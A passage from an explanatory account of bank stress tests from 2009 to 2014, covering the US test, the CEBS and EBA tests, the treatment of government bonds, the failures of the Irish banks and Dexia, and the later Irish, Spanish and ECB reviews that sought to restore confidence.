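Critics called the scenario too mild both when the supervisors announced it and when they published the results. In June, the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress had created to oversee the rescue money, noted in *Stress Testing and Shoring Up Bank Capital* (2009) that unemployment had already reached 9.4 percent. The panel recommended repeating the test if average unemployment for the year exceeded the 8.9 percent in the adverse scenario, which it later did. One witness had also warned the panel that defaults on commercial property loans would rise after 2010, beyond the period the test covered.

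The Federal Reserve had answered part of this criticism in its design paper. It conceded that the economy had worsened since February but noted that the scenario's unemployment rate of 10.3 percent for 2010 was still above the latest forecasts, which averaged 9.3 percent, and that the fall in house prices remained severe. It had never meant the scenario to be a worst case. In the results paper, it called the test "deliberately stringent" because it required banks to have capital left over after the crisis. Two outside experts hired by the panel, Eric Talley and Johan Walden, found the model conservative and reasonable but complained that outsiders could not repeat the calculations or vary the assumptions.

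The second charge was that banks had bargained their capital needs down. Press reports soon after the results claimed that this had happened in the two weeks after supervisors gave the banks their first findings in late April. The published figures show the total need falling from $185 billion to $75 billion. The Federal Reserve attributed the reduction to sales and share exchanges that banks had completed or signed since the end of 2008 and to unexpectedly good first-quarter revenue. Citigroup accounts for $87 billion of the $110 billion reduction, much of it from exchanging preferred shares for common ones. The adjustments also raised some banks' needs, including GMAC's by $4.8 billion.

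These explanations account for the published reduction but not for any changes the supervisors made to their first findings before publication. The Federal Reserve also credited banks with nearly $20 billion of extra first-quarter revenue but did not change the scenario, although unemployment forecasts had worsened over the same months. The design paper of 24 April gave no figures for the hurdles. Officials explained the 6 and 4 percent figures in the joint statement of 6 May, when they already knew the banks' results. This does not prove that they changed the test to suit the banks, but they had more room to do so than the regulator in a model of Bayesian persuasion, who must fix the whole design in advance.

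### Why confidence returned

The Federal Reserve's explanation is that publication gave investors information they lacked. Supervisors normally keep their findings about individual banks secret, but the Federal Reserve published them to reduce uncertainty. Officials at the banks, the rating agencies and the regulators told GAO that this had worked, though most had a stake in the test's reputation. *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* (Morgan, 2011) reports share-price evidence that investors already knew which banks were short of capital but not by how much. BID Daily Newsletter's *Less Stress Than Expected* (2009), written for bankers the day after the results, likewise attributed the relief mainly to investors having expected worse.

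Other economists give more credit to the promise of public money. The results made that promise easier to believe, because anyone could compare a need of $75 billion with the roughly $400 billion left in the rescue fund. But the promise had been public since February, and American share prices kept falling until 9 March, then rose for two months before the results came out. The timing of the market recovery therefore doesn't closely match either the promise or the publication.

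Fear of nationalisation may have mattered as much as fear of insolvency. A government that takes over a bank can protect depositors and still wipe out shareholders, so investors who expect a takeover will not buy new shares. The agencies' statement of 23 February included a "strong presumption" that banks would stay in private hands. American Banker's *Regulators Reiterate Desire to Keep Major Banks in Private Hands* described this as an effort to stop rampant speculation. A companion article, *Prepping for the Test*, questioned whether the promise was consistent with issuing shares that would eventually make the government an owner. The doubt was reasonable, but banks raised $39 billion by November, which suggests that investors came to believe the promise.

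Better revenue in early 2009 and steadier house prices from the summer also made it easier for banks to raise capital and kept their losses low. These conditions explain the later success better than they explain the calm in May, since forecasters were more pessimistic about unemployment in April than in February. The government was guaranteeing some of the banks' new debt at the time, which gave creditors a reason to keep lending whatever the test found.

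The published figures and the government's money probably depended on each other. Publishing Citigroup's $92.6 billion gap could have started a run if the government had not also offered money, and investors could not have judged whether the money was enough without the figures. This is an inference, because the government did both at once and nobody can observe the effect of either alone.

The 2009 test is only one case, but it shows that a government can name its weak banks during a crisis without starting a run on them. It is much weaker evidence about a government that has less money or finds a much larger shortfall. If the supervisors had found a shortfall of $600 billion, the rescue fund could not have covered it, and nobody knows whether they would have published the figure.

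## The official record of the European tests of 2009 to 2011

In May 2009, the month the Federal Reserve published its results, European Union (EU) finance ministers asked for a test of European banks. They gave the job to CEBS, a committee of national bank supervisors, which ran a second test in 2010. The European Banking Authority (EBA) replaced CEBS in 2011 and ran a third. The three tests found capital shortfalls totaling €6 billion, while American supervisors had told ten of the 19 banks they tested to raise a total of $75 billion.

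| | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks in the results | 22 | 91 | 90 |
| EU output in the adverse scenario | −5.2% in 2009, −2.7% in 2010 | 0.0% in 2010, −0.4% in 2011 | 4 points below the forecast |
| Hurdle | None announced | 6% Tier 1 | 5% core tier 1 |
| Banks below the hurdle | None under 6% Tier 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Total shortfall | None | €3.5bn | €2.5bn |
| Published for each bank | Nothing | Capital, losses, government bonds | The same, in more detail |

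### Totals without names

CEBS (2009) announced the results of the first test in a short press release on 1 October. The test covered 22 large cross-border banking groups, which held 60 percent of the EU's bank assets. The adverse scenario's assumptions were severe, with house prices falling by 14 percent in the first year and 15 percent in the second. Economic growth over the two years was 3.8 percentage points below the baseline, compared with 2.9 points in the American test.

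The banks could lose almost €400 billion, yet their combined Tier 1 ratio stayed above 8 percent and no bank fell below 6 percent. CEBS attributed this partly to better earnings forecasts but largely to the capital and guarantees that governments had already given the banks.

Each national supervisor tested its own banks, and CEBS combined the results. CEBS published no results for individual banks and did not list the 22 that were tested. It said it wanted to give policymakers an overall picture, not to measure how much capital individual banks needed, so the test arguably did what the ministers had asked for. But investors got little from it because, like the test in the earlier example that passes all 40 banks, it gave lenders no reason to prefer one bank to another.

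### A wider test during the Greek crisis

By the spring of 2010, investors doubted that Greece could repay its debts. In May, European governments and the International Monetary Fund agreed to lend Greece money, and the euro area countries set up the European Financial Stability Facility (EFSF), a fund for lending to governments in difficulty.

Supervisors had agreed on the main scenario in March and now added a fall in government bond prices. They tested 26 large banks in April and May, and in June decided to include smaller national ones. On 17 June, the EU's heads of government decided to publish the results bank by bank. Officials therefore had a first look at the largest banks before anyone had committed to publishing, whereas Bayesian persuasion assumes that the commitment comes first. Outsiders cannot tell whether that first look affected the decision.

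According to CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010), the 91 banks held 65 percent of the EU's bank assets. In the adverse scenario, the European economy stood still in 2010 and shrank by 0.4 percent in 2011. This was mild compared with the 4.2 percent contraction of 2009, but growth over the two years was three percentage points lower than in the benchmark. Short-term interest rates rose by 1.25 percentage points. CEBS acknowledged that higher rates would also raise some banks' lending income, which made the test easier for them.

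Most of the large cross-border banks ran the scenario through their own models. Smaller banks generally used simpler calculations with default rates that the European Central Bank (ECB) supplied. National supervisors checked the work and took responsibility for the results, and CEBS then compared the results across countries.

The banks lost €566 billion in the scenario, and their combined Tier 1 ratio fell from 10.3 to 9.2 percent. Seven banks fell below the 6 percent hurdle, with a total shortfall of €3.5 billion. All the banks' starting capital included about €170 billion from governments, without which the final combined ratio would have been about 8 percent. The ECB called the exercise "comprehensive and rigorous".

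CEBS described its hurdle of 6 percent Tier 1 capital as being in line with the American one, but the American test also had a hurdle for common capital. CEBS left that one out because EU countries had no shared definition of common capital, the strictest kind, so results would not have been comparable. This left the European test with only the hurdle that almost no American bank had failed to meet. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011) reports the criticism that 6 percent was too easy to pass and that national supervisors did not define Tier 1 consistently.

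### Why most government bonds escaped

The ECB set a "haircut", or percentage fall in value, for each government's bonds. The haircuts were 4.7 percent for Germany, 7.4 for Italy, 12.0 for Spain, 12.8 for Ireland and 23.1 for Greece. The Greek figure was nearly twice the 12.4 percent that five-year Greek bonds had lost in the first five months of 2010.

Banks applied these haircuts only to bonds in their trading book, which holds assets for sale and values them at market prices. They kept most of their government bonds in the banking book, which holds assets a bank means to keep and does not normally mark down. The shock also caused losses in the banking book indirectly, because a government's higher borrowing costs spread to firms and households, and more of them default. This added €28 billion to the €39 billion of losses from bonds in trading books.

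Suppose that Bank A, the invented bank from the first section, owns 15 of government bonds and that all of them are Greek. After loan losses and income, its ratio is 7 percent. If it holds the bonds in its banking book, it loses nothing more and clears the 6 percent hurdle. If it holds them in its trading book, it loses 23.1 percent of 15, or about 3.5, and fails with a ratio of 3.5 percent.

CEBS's *Questions & Answers 2010 EU-wide stress testing exercise* (2010) defends the choice by arguing that a bank that keeps its government bonds until repayment loses money only if the government defaults. CEBS ruled out default because the EFSF existed and every participating country had committed to it. It added that the published figures for each bank's bonds would let readers make their own assessment.

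The argument makes sense if no bank ever has to sell its bonds. But in the scenario, Greece paid 13.9 percent interest on five-year bonds, a rate lenders demand only when they think default is quite likely. CEBS therefore tested the effects of investors fearing a default, while assuming that banks could wait until the fear passed.

The EFSF was also a weaker reassurance for banks than for governments. CEBS explained in the same document that the fund could not give money to banks directly. It could lend to a government, which could pass the money on, but only as part of a wider economic programme for that country. A government that borrowed to rescue its banks would owe more, which could reduce the value of the bonds those banks already held. Most countries did have national schemes for supporting banks, but these depended on the government's own credit. This resembles the situation in *Runs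 versus Lemons*, where governments with weak finances avoid tests that reveal a lot.

### The OECD recalculation

Blundell-Wignall and Slovik (2010), two economists at the OECD, calculated what would have happened if the haircuts had covered every government bond. Their summary, *EU banks and sovereign debt exposures*, draws on their working paper, *The EU Stress Test and Sovereign Debt Exposures*. They found that banks kept about 83 percent of their government bonds in the banking book.

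| Bonds marked down | Loss | Share of banks' Tier 1 capital |
|---|---|---|
| Trading book only, as in the test | €26bn | 2% |
| Banking book | €139bn | 12% |
| Both | €165bn | over 14% |

Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain accounted for €90 billion of the €165 billion. The calculation is approximate because CEBS's own figure for trading-book losses was €39 billion.

An extra €139 billion in losses would have raised the test's total by a quarter and reduced the final Tier 1 ratio from 9.2 percent to about 8 percent. The banking system as a whole would still have passed comfortably. The losses would have been concentrated in particular countries, because banks hold a lot of their own government's debt. Greek banks held Greek government debt equal to 226 percent of their Tier 1 capital, so a 23.1 percent haircut would have removed about half of that capital.

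Blundell-Wignall and Slovik thought CEBS could reasonably assume that no country would default before 2012, because the rescue money more than covered what the weakest governments needed to borrow. They had two objections to the test. First, whoever winds up a failed bank has to sell its bonds at the market price, so the bank's creditors care about losses that its accounts leave out. Second, investors were looking beyond the two years of the test, to when the rescue money would run out.

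The €165 billion is best read as the loss if every bank had to sell its bonds in the scenario. It overstates what banks would lose if they could keep the bonds and governments repaid them. For 83 percent of the bonds, the test assumed that no bank would have to sell. Neither the €165 billion nor the test's own figure estimates the loss if only a few banks had to sell, which was the most likely kind of trouble.

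### A stricter ratio in 2011

The European Banking Authority's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011), published on 15 July, describes a tougher test than the one in 2010. The hurdle was a core tier 1 capital ratio of 5 percent, compared with a tier 1 ratio of 6 percent the year before. Core tier 1 excluded most of the hybrid instruments, part debt and part shares, that had counted in 2010. Banks' tier 1 capital was 17 percent larger than their core tier 1 capital, so the new hurdle was stricter than the drop from 6 to 5 percent suggests.

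The banks again made the calculations themselves. National supervisors reviewed them, and then EBA staff and experts from several countries sent them back for changes in three rounds. Some banks had assumed that rising interest rates would increase their income, because they would charge borrowers more without paying much more for their own funding. The EBA capped their interest income at its 2010 level, but it relied on the banks and their national supervisors to judge the quality of loans. It found that banks assumed very different default rates for the same type of loan in the same country, and it lacked the data to explain why.

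With only the capital they had at the end of 2010, 20 banks would have fallen below the hurdle, by €26.8 billion in total. The EBA also counted capital that banks had raised or firmly arranged by the end of April, six weeks after it published the method. With that capital included, eight banks still failed, by a total of €2.5 billion. All eight were fairly small, and five were Spanish, two Greek and one Austrian. Another 16 banks ended up with capital ratios between 5 and 6 percent.

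The gap between 20 and eight can be read as evidence for or against the test. Banks added about €50 billion of capital from January to April, and the EBA attributed this partly to their wish to do well in the test. If the test led weak banks to strengthen themselves before the results came out, it achieved something that the number of failures does not show. But a third of the money came from governments, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia, and Ireland would have had to rescue its banks even without the test.

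The national supervisors of the eight banks that failed announced that those banks would have passed if the EBA had counted capital raised later and some kinds of reserves. A German regional bank withdrew late in the process, after the EBA refused to count some of its capital, so the results cover 90 banks instead of 91.

### Provisions instead of a default

The 2011 test did make banks set money aside for government bonds in the banking book. In March, the EBA told banks to treat these bonds like any other loan and estimate the chance of default themselves. Their estimates were inconsistent, and in June the EBA set a minimum. Banks had to assume that credit-rating agencies downgraded weaker governments, by two steps for those rated AA to A− and by four for those rated BBB+ or below. The new rating determined a probability of default, and the EBA assumed that a defaulting government would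 fail to repay 40 percent of what it owed.

For the lowest rating short of default, the probability was 36.15 percent, so the provision was 0.3615 × 0.40, or about 14.5 percent of the bond's value. The table applies each treatment to Bank A, assuming that its bonds are Greek and all its capital is core tier 1.

| Treatment of Bank A's bonds | Loss on bonds | Capital ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
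| 2010 test, banking book | 0 | 7.0% | Passes 6% |
| 2010 test, trading book | 3.5 | 3.5% | Fails 6% |
| 2011 test, banking book | 2.2 | 4.8% | Fails 5% |
| Greece defaults and repays 60% | 6.0 | 1.0% | Fails either |

The 2011 rule is a clear improvement, since Bank A no longer passes. But the 14.5 percent provision is an average over cases in which Greece defaults and cases in which it does not. Such an average works well for a thousand mortgages, because roughly the expected number will go bad. With a single government, Bank A will lose either nothing or 6, not the average of 2.2.

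The provisions were very small for most bonds. They totaled €11.5 billion across the 90 banks, about 0.6 percent of the €1.8 trillion of European government debt the banks owned. By the EBA's figures, the banks had claims of €98 billion on the Greek state. If Greece had defaulted on all of this debt and repaid 60 percent, the banks would have lost about €39 billion.

The EBA gave reasons for not including a Greek default in the test. Greek banks held two thirds of the Greek debt, and rescue packages already existed to cover their losses. The EBA also said that its approach respected the EU's commitment to prevent any member state from defaulting, and that dealing with the debt crisis was the job of governments. These reasons concern what a European authority could appropriately assume in public, and have little to do with whether a default was likely. An official scenario in which Greece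 defaulted would have cast doubt on a promise that EU governments were making at the time. That may be a good reason for leaving it out, but the omission meant that investors could not treat a pass as evidence that a bank would survive a default.

The EBA acknowledged another limit, warning that a worsening debt crisis could make it harder and more expensive for banks to borrow, and that such indirect effects might matter more than the direct losses on bonds.

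### The Irish banks

Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed the test of July 2010. In November, Ireland asked for an international rescue, largely because of the cost of supporting its banks. The two banks needed a great deal of new capital, most of it from the Irish government.

The Irish banks' losses came mainly from property loans, which were in the test, so the omission of a government default does not explain this false pass. By Blundell-Wignall and Slovik's count, the banks' holdings of Irish government debt were worth only 26 percent of their Tier 1 capital, and a 12.8 percent haircut would have reduced that capital by about 3 percent.

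Part of the problem seems to lie in the default rates that the ECB supplied for the 2010 scenario. The probability of default on mortgages rose by 36 percent in Germany between 2009 and 2011, but by only 3.6 percent in Ireland. For loans to companies, it rose by 58 percent in Germany and 22 percent in Ireland. Irish property had already collapsed by the end of 2009, so the Irish rates may have started from a much higher level. Large banks could also use their own models instead of the ECB's rates. Even so, the scenario added little stress for a country whose banks were about to need rescuing. If a bank's books understated its existing losses, a small percentage increase in default rates would leave out most of the unrecorded losses.

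The European Banking Authority's *Results of the 2011 EU-wide Stress Test under the adverse scenario* (2011) show how different the Irish banks looked a year later.

| Bank | Core tier 1 ratio, end of 2010 | After the scenario | After the scenario, with capital arranged by April 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied Irish Banks | 3.7% | −2.8% | 10.0% |
| Bank of Ireland | 8.4% | 3.4% | 7.1% |
| Irish Life and Permanent | 10.6% | −1.9% | 20.4% |
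| Dexia | 12.1% | 10.4% | 10.4% |

Without new capital, all three Irish banks would have failed the 2011 test, and two would have had no capital left. They passed because of the rescue. The 2011 test showed Irish losses much more fully than the 2010 test had, but by then the losses were public and there was money to cover them.

### Dexia

Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that specialised in lending to local governments, began the 2011 test with a capital ratio of 12.1 percent and still had 10.4 percent after the crisis scenario. Only 11 of the 90 banks finished higher. In October, less than three months after the results, the Belgian, French and Luxembourg governments broke up the bank.

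Dexia depended on short-term borrowing. This had nearly destroyed it in 2008, when lenders stopped lending, depositors withdrew €15 billion and governments had to provide €6 billion of capital. The New Bagehot Project's *Belgium, France, Luxembourg*, a Yale case study of the bank, reports that Dexia needed €96 billion of short-term funding in September 2011. It also faced demands for €44 billion of collateral on its interest rate swaps. A bank that lends at fixed rates uses these swaps to protect itself against rising rates. When rates fall, the swaps lose value and the other side asks for collateral at once, while the bank gains from its fixed-rate loans only over many years.

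Long-term interest rates in the safest euro area countries fell sharply in the summer of 2011, whereas the EBA's adverse scenario had them rising. A rise would probably have reduced the demands for collateral, Dexia's most urgent problem, so in that respect the scenario was less severe than what happened.

On 3 October, the rating agency Moody's said it might downgrade Dexia's main banks. Depositors in Belgium and Luxembourg began withdrawing money on a large scale, and a week later Belgium agreed to buy Dexia's Belgian bank for €4 billion.

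Dexia also had losses that the test had missed. It owned €22 billion of government bonds, some of which lost more than 21 percent of their value. Andrea Enria, the EBA's chairman, pointed out that Dexia, like many other banks, put its government bonds in an accounting category that did not require more capital when they fell in value. He said this would have to change, according to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011). Dexia lost €11.6 billion in 2011, which wiped out its capital. A hurried break-up causes losses of its own, however, so this loss does not prove that the bank was insolvent in July.

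Still, Dexia's funding gap was far larger than the losses. Losing half the value of all its government bonds would have cost the bank €11 billion, and it had to find several times that amount in cash. The 2010 test did not examine whether banks could keep borrowing. In the 2011 test, banks had to pay more for funding but could always get it.

A harsher test of the same kind could have identified the Irish banks, because they were short of capital and a more realistic estimate of their loan losses would have shown it. But a hurdle high enough to fail Dexia would also have failed 78 other banks. To identify Dexia, the EBA would have needed to ask how long each bank could last if its lenders withdrew their money.

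Fear of losses and loss of funding are connected, however. Dexia's lenders had reason to worry about its bonds, and a bank with more capital can reassure its lenders for longer. Irish banks were also losing deposits in the autumn of 2010. Capital tests have some use against runs, but a bank's capital ratio after a recession is a poor guide to how fast lenders and depositors can withdraw their money.

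A spokesperson for the European Commission, the EU's executive, defended the test on 5 October, saying that it had been completely open about banks' government bonds and that conditions had deteriorated since July. Michel Barnier, the commissioner responsible for financial markets, had made the same point the day before, adding that the problem was now more about liquidity, meaning ready cash, than solvency.

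Barnier was largely right about what went wrong at Dexia, but his explanation also implies that the test had measured something else. The defence that conditions had changed is weaker, because supervisors run stress tests to learn what happens when conditions get worse, and the EBA itself had warned in July that the debt crisis could cut off banks' funding. Dexia's dependence on short-term lenders had been public since 2008. The Belgian journalist Pierre-Henri Thomas, whom the New Bagehot Project cites, puts much of the blame for the bank's fate on European authorities for failing to design an adequate test.

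EU finance ministers had already discussed improving the tests at a meeting in Wrocław in September. Agence Europe reported that they did so because the 2011 test, though more demanding than the previous one, had done nothing to reassure the markets.

### What the bond figures were worth

Officials had a better defence in the data they published with the verdicts. In September 2010, CEBS (2010) called the figures for each bank's government bonds an essential part of the exercise that complemented a scenario without a default. In this view, the supervisor's scenario need not include every disaster, because investors can use the data to estimate other losses. An investor who expects Greece to repay 60 percent can look up a bank's Greek bonds and subtract 40 percent of their value from its capital.

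The Reserve Bank of Australia used figures from the 2011 test to compile a table showing, for example, that French banks held €41 billion of Italian government debt and German banks €33 billion. The 2011 data also included bond maturity dates and exposures through derivatives. With this information, investors could partly replace the supervisors' judgement with their own, which they could not do in 2009.

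This limits how much a lenient verdict can hide. In the persuasion example, investors know that six of the 30 banks that pass are weak but cannot tell which. Once the supervisor publishes each bank's government bond holdings, investors who worry about a particular government can tell which banks are exposed to it, even if all of them pass.

The figures had gaps. In 2010, banks reported their holdings before allowing for collateral or hedging, although they could subtract some offsetting positions in the trading book, and CEBS warned that the numbers were not comparable with other published statistics. More important, the figures covered only a risk that was already widely discussed. Investors could not have used them to see the danger in Irish property loans or how soon Dexia's lenders could ask for their money back.

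## The official record of how discredited tests were repaired

Two Irish banks passed the July 2010 test and then needed rescuing, which gave investors little reason to trust the next passing result. Between 2011 and 2014, Irish, Spanish and European authorities tried four times to regain that trust, and each time they found a capital gap of at least €24 billion. The three European tests of 2009 to 2011 had found a combined gap of €6 billion.

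### Ireland hires an outside firm

Ireland had to test its banks again as a condition of its €85 billion rescue (European Sources Online, 2011). The Central Bank of Ireland tested four banks and hired BlackRock Solutions, an American firm that analyses loan portfolios, to estimate the losses.

The Central Bank of Ireland's *The Financial Measures Programme Report* (2011) shows how projected losses on banks' loans became a capital requirement. BlackRock used data on the banks' loans to project losses as far ahead as 2040. In the adverse scenario, where unemployment reached 15.8 percent and house prices fell by 17 percent in 2011 and 19 percent in 2012, lifetime losses came to €43 billion. The Central Bank did not demand that much capital, because banks had already set money aside and would earn income. It counted €27.7 billion of losses in the three years to 2013, including losses on loans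 that would default by then but cost the banks money only later.

| Step in the adverse scenario | €bn |
|---|---|
| Core tier 1 capital, end of 2010 | 13.3 |
| Money already set aside for bad loans | +9.9 |
| Operating profit, 2011–13 | +3.9 |
| Loan losses | −27.7 |
| Losses on selling assets | −13.2 |
| Capital raised since the end of 2010 | +3.5 |
| Capital left at the end of 2013 | −10.3 |
| Capital needed for a ratio of 6 percent | 8.4 |
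| Shortfall | 18.7 |
| Extra buffers | 5.3 |
| Total to raise | 24.0 |

The Central Bank set each bank a target for its loans relative to its deposits, so that the banks would depend less on short-term borrowing. Banks had to sell assets to meet the target, and the Central Bank counted €13.2 billion in likely losses from those sales. The European tests had no equivalent to this €13.2 billion.

According to figures from the Department of Finance (2011), €5.7 billion of the €18.5 billion that Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland needed was left over from an Irish exercise in 2010, after the target ratio rose from 8 to 12 percent.

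The government promised that the banks would reach the target. The total was above the €18–23 billion that analysts had expected but within the €35 billion that the rescue programme reserved for banks, according to ForexLive's *Adds More Comments From Irish Central Bank, Honohan, Analyst*. The state had already provided its banks with €46.3 billion in support, according to a table in the records of the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2011).

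The Central Bank wrote that the lifetime losses it estimated were unlikely to happen, and that it had chosen a harsh estimate to make the capital requirement persuasive to the market. Taxpayers therefore paid partly for credibility, since a milder test might have produced a smaller requirement that nobody believed.

Later events suggest that the estimate was severe but not absurd. The Central Bank of Ireland's *PCAR 2011 Review* (2013) compared the banks' results up to June 2012 with the test, which covers only half of the three years. Without the new capital, the banks were about halfway between the expected and adverse cases. They had recognised 112 percent of the loan losses in the expected case and 63 percent of those in the adverse case. Asset sales had cost only €3.4 billion, partly because some banks sold less than planned. One of the four banks, by then called Permanent TSB, fell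 about €0.9 billion short in the ECB's 2014 test, although the 2011 capital should have lifted its ratio above 30 percent.

Confidence returned slowly after the Irish test. In *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing*, Ong and Pazarbasioglu (2014), then economists at the IMF, count the test as a success. They measure its effect from September 2011, when an IMF review confirmed that Ireland was carrying out the plan. Over roughly the next six months, Irish financial shares rose by 79 percent, and the yearly cost of insuring Irish government debt against default fell by 1.9 percentage points. But during their "before" period, most of which came after the Central Bank had published its results, the shares fell by 67 percent and the cost of insurance rose by 2 percentage points.

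New shares issued to the state reduced the value of the old ones, so the fall in share prices does not show that the test had failed. The rising cost of insurance is stronger evidence of failure. Euro area leaders also cut the interest on Ireland's rescue loans in July 2011, so the recovery had at least one other cause.

### Government bonds at market prices

In October 2011, the month three governments broke up Dexia, European leaders agreed that large banks should have a core tier 1 ratio of 9 percent by the following June. The EBA ran a capital exercise to calculate each bank's shortfall. It used the banks' actual capital, without simulating a recession, and revalued their government bonds at September 2011 market prices, including the banking-book bonds that the July test had barely adjusted.

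Bank A, the invented bank, holds 15 of government bonds. If they trade a fifth below the value in its accounts, it loses 3 of its capital of 10. Its ratio drops to 7 percent, leaving it 2 short of the target before any crisis begins.

In December the EBA announced a total shortfall of about €115 billion, 46 times the figure it had published in July. The two figures are not directly comparable because the target had risen from 5 to 9 percent. Even so, the exercise answered the main complaint about the earlier tests.

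Funding was less certain than in Ireland. Banks were to look to private investors first and then to their own governments, which could borrow from the EFSF if necessary. TheJournal.ie's *Good news* (2011) reported that Irish banks needed no more capital because they had already raised it after the March test.

Ong and Pazarbasioglu find that the results and a new ECB lending programme together halted the loss of confidence in European governments. The ECB announced the programme on the day the EBA published its figures, and banks took about €1 trillion in three-year loans. These loans directly addressed the shortage of cash that had brought down Dexia. It is unknown how investors would have reacted to a capital shortfall of €115 billion without them.

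### The cost to borrowers

A bank can raise its capital ratio by raising capital or by shrinking its assets. After the fall in its bonds, Bank A has capital of 7 and needs a ratio of 9 percent. It can raise 2 from investors or cut its risk-weighted assets from 100 to about 78. Its shareholders may well prefer to cut assets when the bank's shares are cheap, since issuing new shares would give new investors much of the bank. If it does cut assets, its borrowers lose their loans in the middle of a downturn.

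The EBA picked banks for its capital exercise in order of size until it had covered half of each country's banking system, so a medium-sized bank could be included in one country while a similar bank in another was left out. Reint Gropp and three co-authors (2019) compared the two groups. They found that the included banks raised their capital ratios mainly by lending less and raised little new equity. Companies that depended on those banks invested less and grew more slowly. Jean-Stéphane Mésonnier and Allen Monks (2015) estimated that each extra percentage point of capital a bank had to find was associated with annual loan growth about 1.2 points lower.

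The EBA had foreseen that banks might cut lending, so it told them to raise capital first through new shares, retained profits and lower bonuses, and told national supervisors to resist plans that reduced credit to the economy. Less lending is not always a loss, since banks with too little capital arguably lend badly by keeping failing customers afloat. But this argument is stronger for loans that weak banks should never have made than for the credit that sound firms also lost.

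The form of the EBA's demand did as much harm as its size. In 2009, American supervisors told each bank how many dollars of capital it needed, and a bank could not meet that demand by shrinking. The EBA set a target ratio instead, which banks could meet by shrinking, a cheaper option than raising capital.

### Spain borrows both money and judges

The Spanish lender Bankia passed the EBA's test in July 2011. In May 2012 it asked the state for €19 billion. A few weeks later, euro area governments offered Spain a loan of up to €100 billion for its banks, before anyone had calculated how much the banks needed in total.

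The Spanish authorities assigned the calculation to consultants. In June, Oliver Wyman and Roland Berger published separate estimates based on broad data about the banking system. Oliver Wyman then ran a full test bank by bank, while audit firms checked samples of loan files and valuers reassessed the property securing the loans. Officials from the European Commission, the ECB, the IMF and the EBA helped oversee the work.

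The results, published in September, covered 14 banking groups with about 90 percent of the system. The scenario assumed that output would shrink by 6.5 percent over three years, and the capital hurdle was 6 percent. The total capital shortfall was about €59 billion, or €54 billion after allowing for mergers and tax, and Bankia's group accounted for nearly €25 billion. Seven groups needed no new capital. Because the test separated the banks so sharply, investors could believe in the strong ones. Spain eventually drew about €41 billion of the loan, and holders of the weak banks' riskier debt absorbed part of the remaining shortfall.

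Ong and Pazarbasioglu find that the daily swings in Spanish financial shares shrank by about two fifths after the September results, and the cost of insuring Spanish government debt fell by 0.9 points. Share prices fell by 6 percent, which they treat as roughly stable. The insurance cost had fallen by 2.9 points after the consultants' first estimates in June, but the months after June also included ECB president Mario Draghi's promise to do whatever it took to preserve the euro and the ECB's plan to buy the bonds of governments in difficulty.

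### The ECB inspects the banks it is about to supervise

In November 2014 the ECB took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks from national authorities. It had a reason to be candid that earlier testers lacked, because it would get the blame for any hidden losses it inherited. In the year before the handover it ran a Comprehensive Assessment of 130 banks, which combined a stress test with an asset quality review.

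The review addressed the overstated loan values in banks' accounts, which seem to have hidden the Irish losses. Inspectors, many from audit firms, checked loan files and collateral using common definitions, and Oliver Wyman advised the ECB on the method. The inspectors cut the value of the banks' assets by about €48 billion and reclassified €136 billion of loans as doubtful or bad. The ECB then used the corrected figures in the stress test, with a hurdle of 5.5 percent in the adverse scenario.

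Twenty-five banks fell short, by €24.6 billion in total. Twelve of them had already covered their gaps by raising capital during 2014, which left 13 banks needing €9.5 billion. As in 2011, much of the effect came before the results, because the new supervisor had announced the inspection a year ahead and banks had spent that year raising capital and cleaning up their books.

The scenario contained no general fall in prices, although euro area inflation was close to zero and falling prices make debts harder to repay. Vítor Constâncio, the ECB's vice-president, explained that the ECB did not expect prices to fall. CEBS had defended leaving out a government default on similar grounds in 2010. It is difficult for a central bank whose task is to prevent deflation to publish a scenario that assumes it, just as it was difficult for CEBS to publish one that assumed a default.

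### Which feature went with success

The table lists the four repairs alongside two earlier tests. The share prices, except in the last row, are Ong and Pazarbasioglu's figures for roughly six months after the results.

| Exercise | Money committed in advance | Outside reviewers | Loan files inspected | Gap found | Market response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, May 2009 | About $400bn | None | No | $185bn, later $75bn | Bank shares +19% |
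| EU, July 2011 | No common fund for banks | None | No | €2.5bn | Bank shares −22% |
| Ireland, March 2011 | €35bn | BlackRock | Yes | €24bn | Shares +79%, counted from September |
| EU, December 2011 | National funds, with loans to governments | None | No | €115bn | Government debt cheaper to insure |
| Spain, September 2012 | Up to €100bn | Oliver Wyman, auditors | Yes | €59bn | Shares −6%, but calmer trading |
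| Euro area, October 2014 | National funds, with a European reserve | Auditors, Oliver Wyman | Yes | €24.6bn | Bank shares slipped the next day |

Committed money is the best-supported explanation for why some tests restored confidence. The money behind the American, Irish and Spanish tests exceeded the capital shortfall, while the test that did worst had no such backing, as the models of public money and candour predict. But money was not enough until investors also saw the plan being carried out. Ireland had its money from November 2010, yet the cost of insuring its debt kept rising for months after the March 2011 test.

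Outside reviewers are not essential, because American supervisors did without them. Ong and Pazarbasioglu argue that outside reviewers become necessary once supervisors have lost their reputation. When American officials acted, bank shares were trading at about book value, whereas Irish bank shares had fallen to about a quarter of it. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues add that hiring consultants helps because a government finds it harder to alter results that somebody else has produced. But the consultants still worked for the authorities, and in Ireland the Central Bank decided how much of BlackRock's estimate to use.

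The size of the capital shortfall that a test reveals is a poor guide to whether the test will reassure investors. A large shortfall reassures them if they already feared the losses and can see who will pay. The Irish total was higher than analysts expected and would have alarmed investors without the rescue programme.

Six cases are too few to separate these influences. Ireland and Spain accepted outside reviewers, loan inspections and European money as one package because the lenders insisted on all three. The ECB's promises of 2012 then lowered borrowing costs across the euro area, including in countries that had published no new test. The evidence is enough to conclude that a candid test can follow a discredited one without causing a panic, but not to determine what the ECB's promises would have achieved without any tests.

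### The auditors return to the European test

The EBA kept running EU-wide tests after 2014, but the EU's auditors thought parts of the old problem remained. The European Court of Auditors' *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (2019) examined the 2018 round, which the EBA had called the most severe so far because output in its scenario ended 8.3 percent below the forecast.

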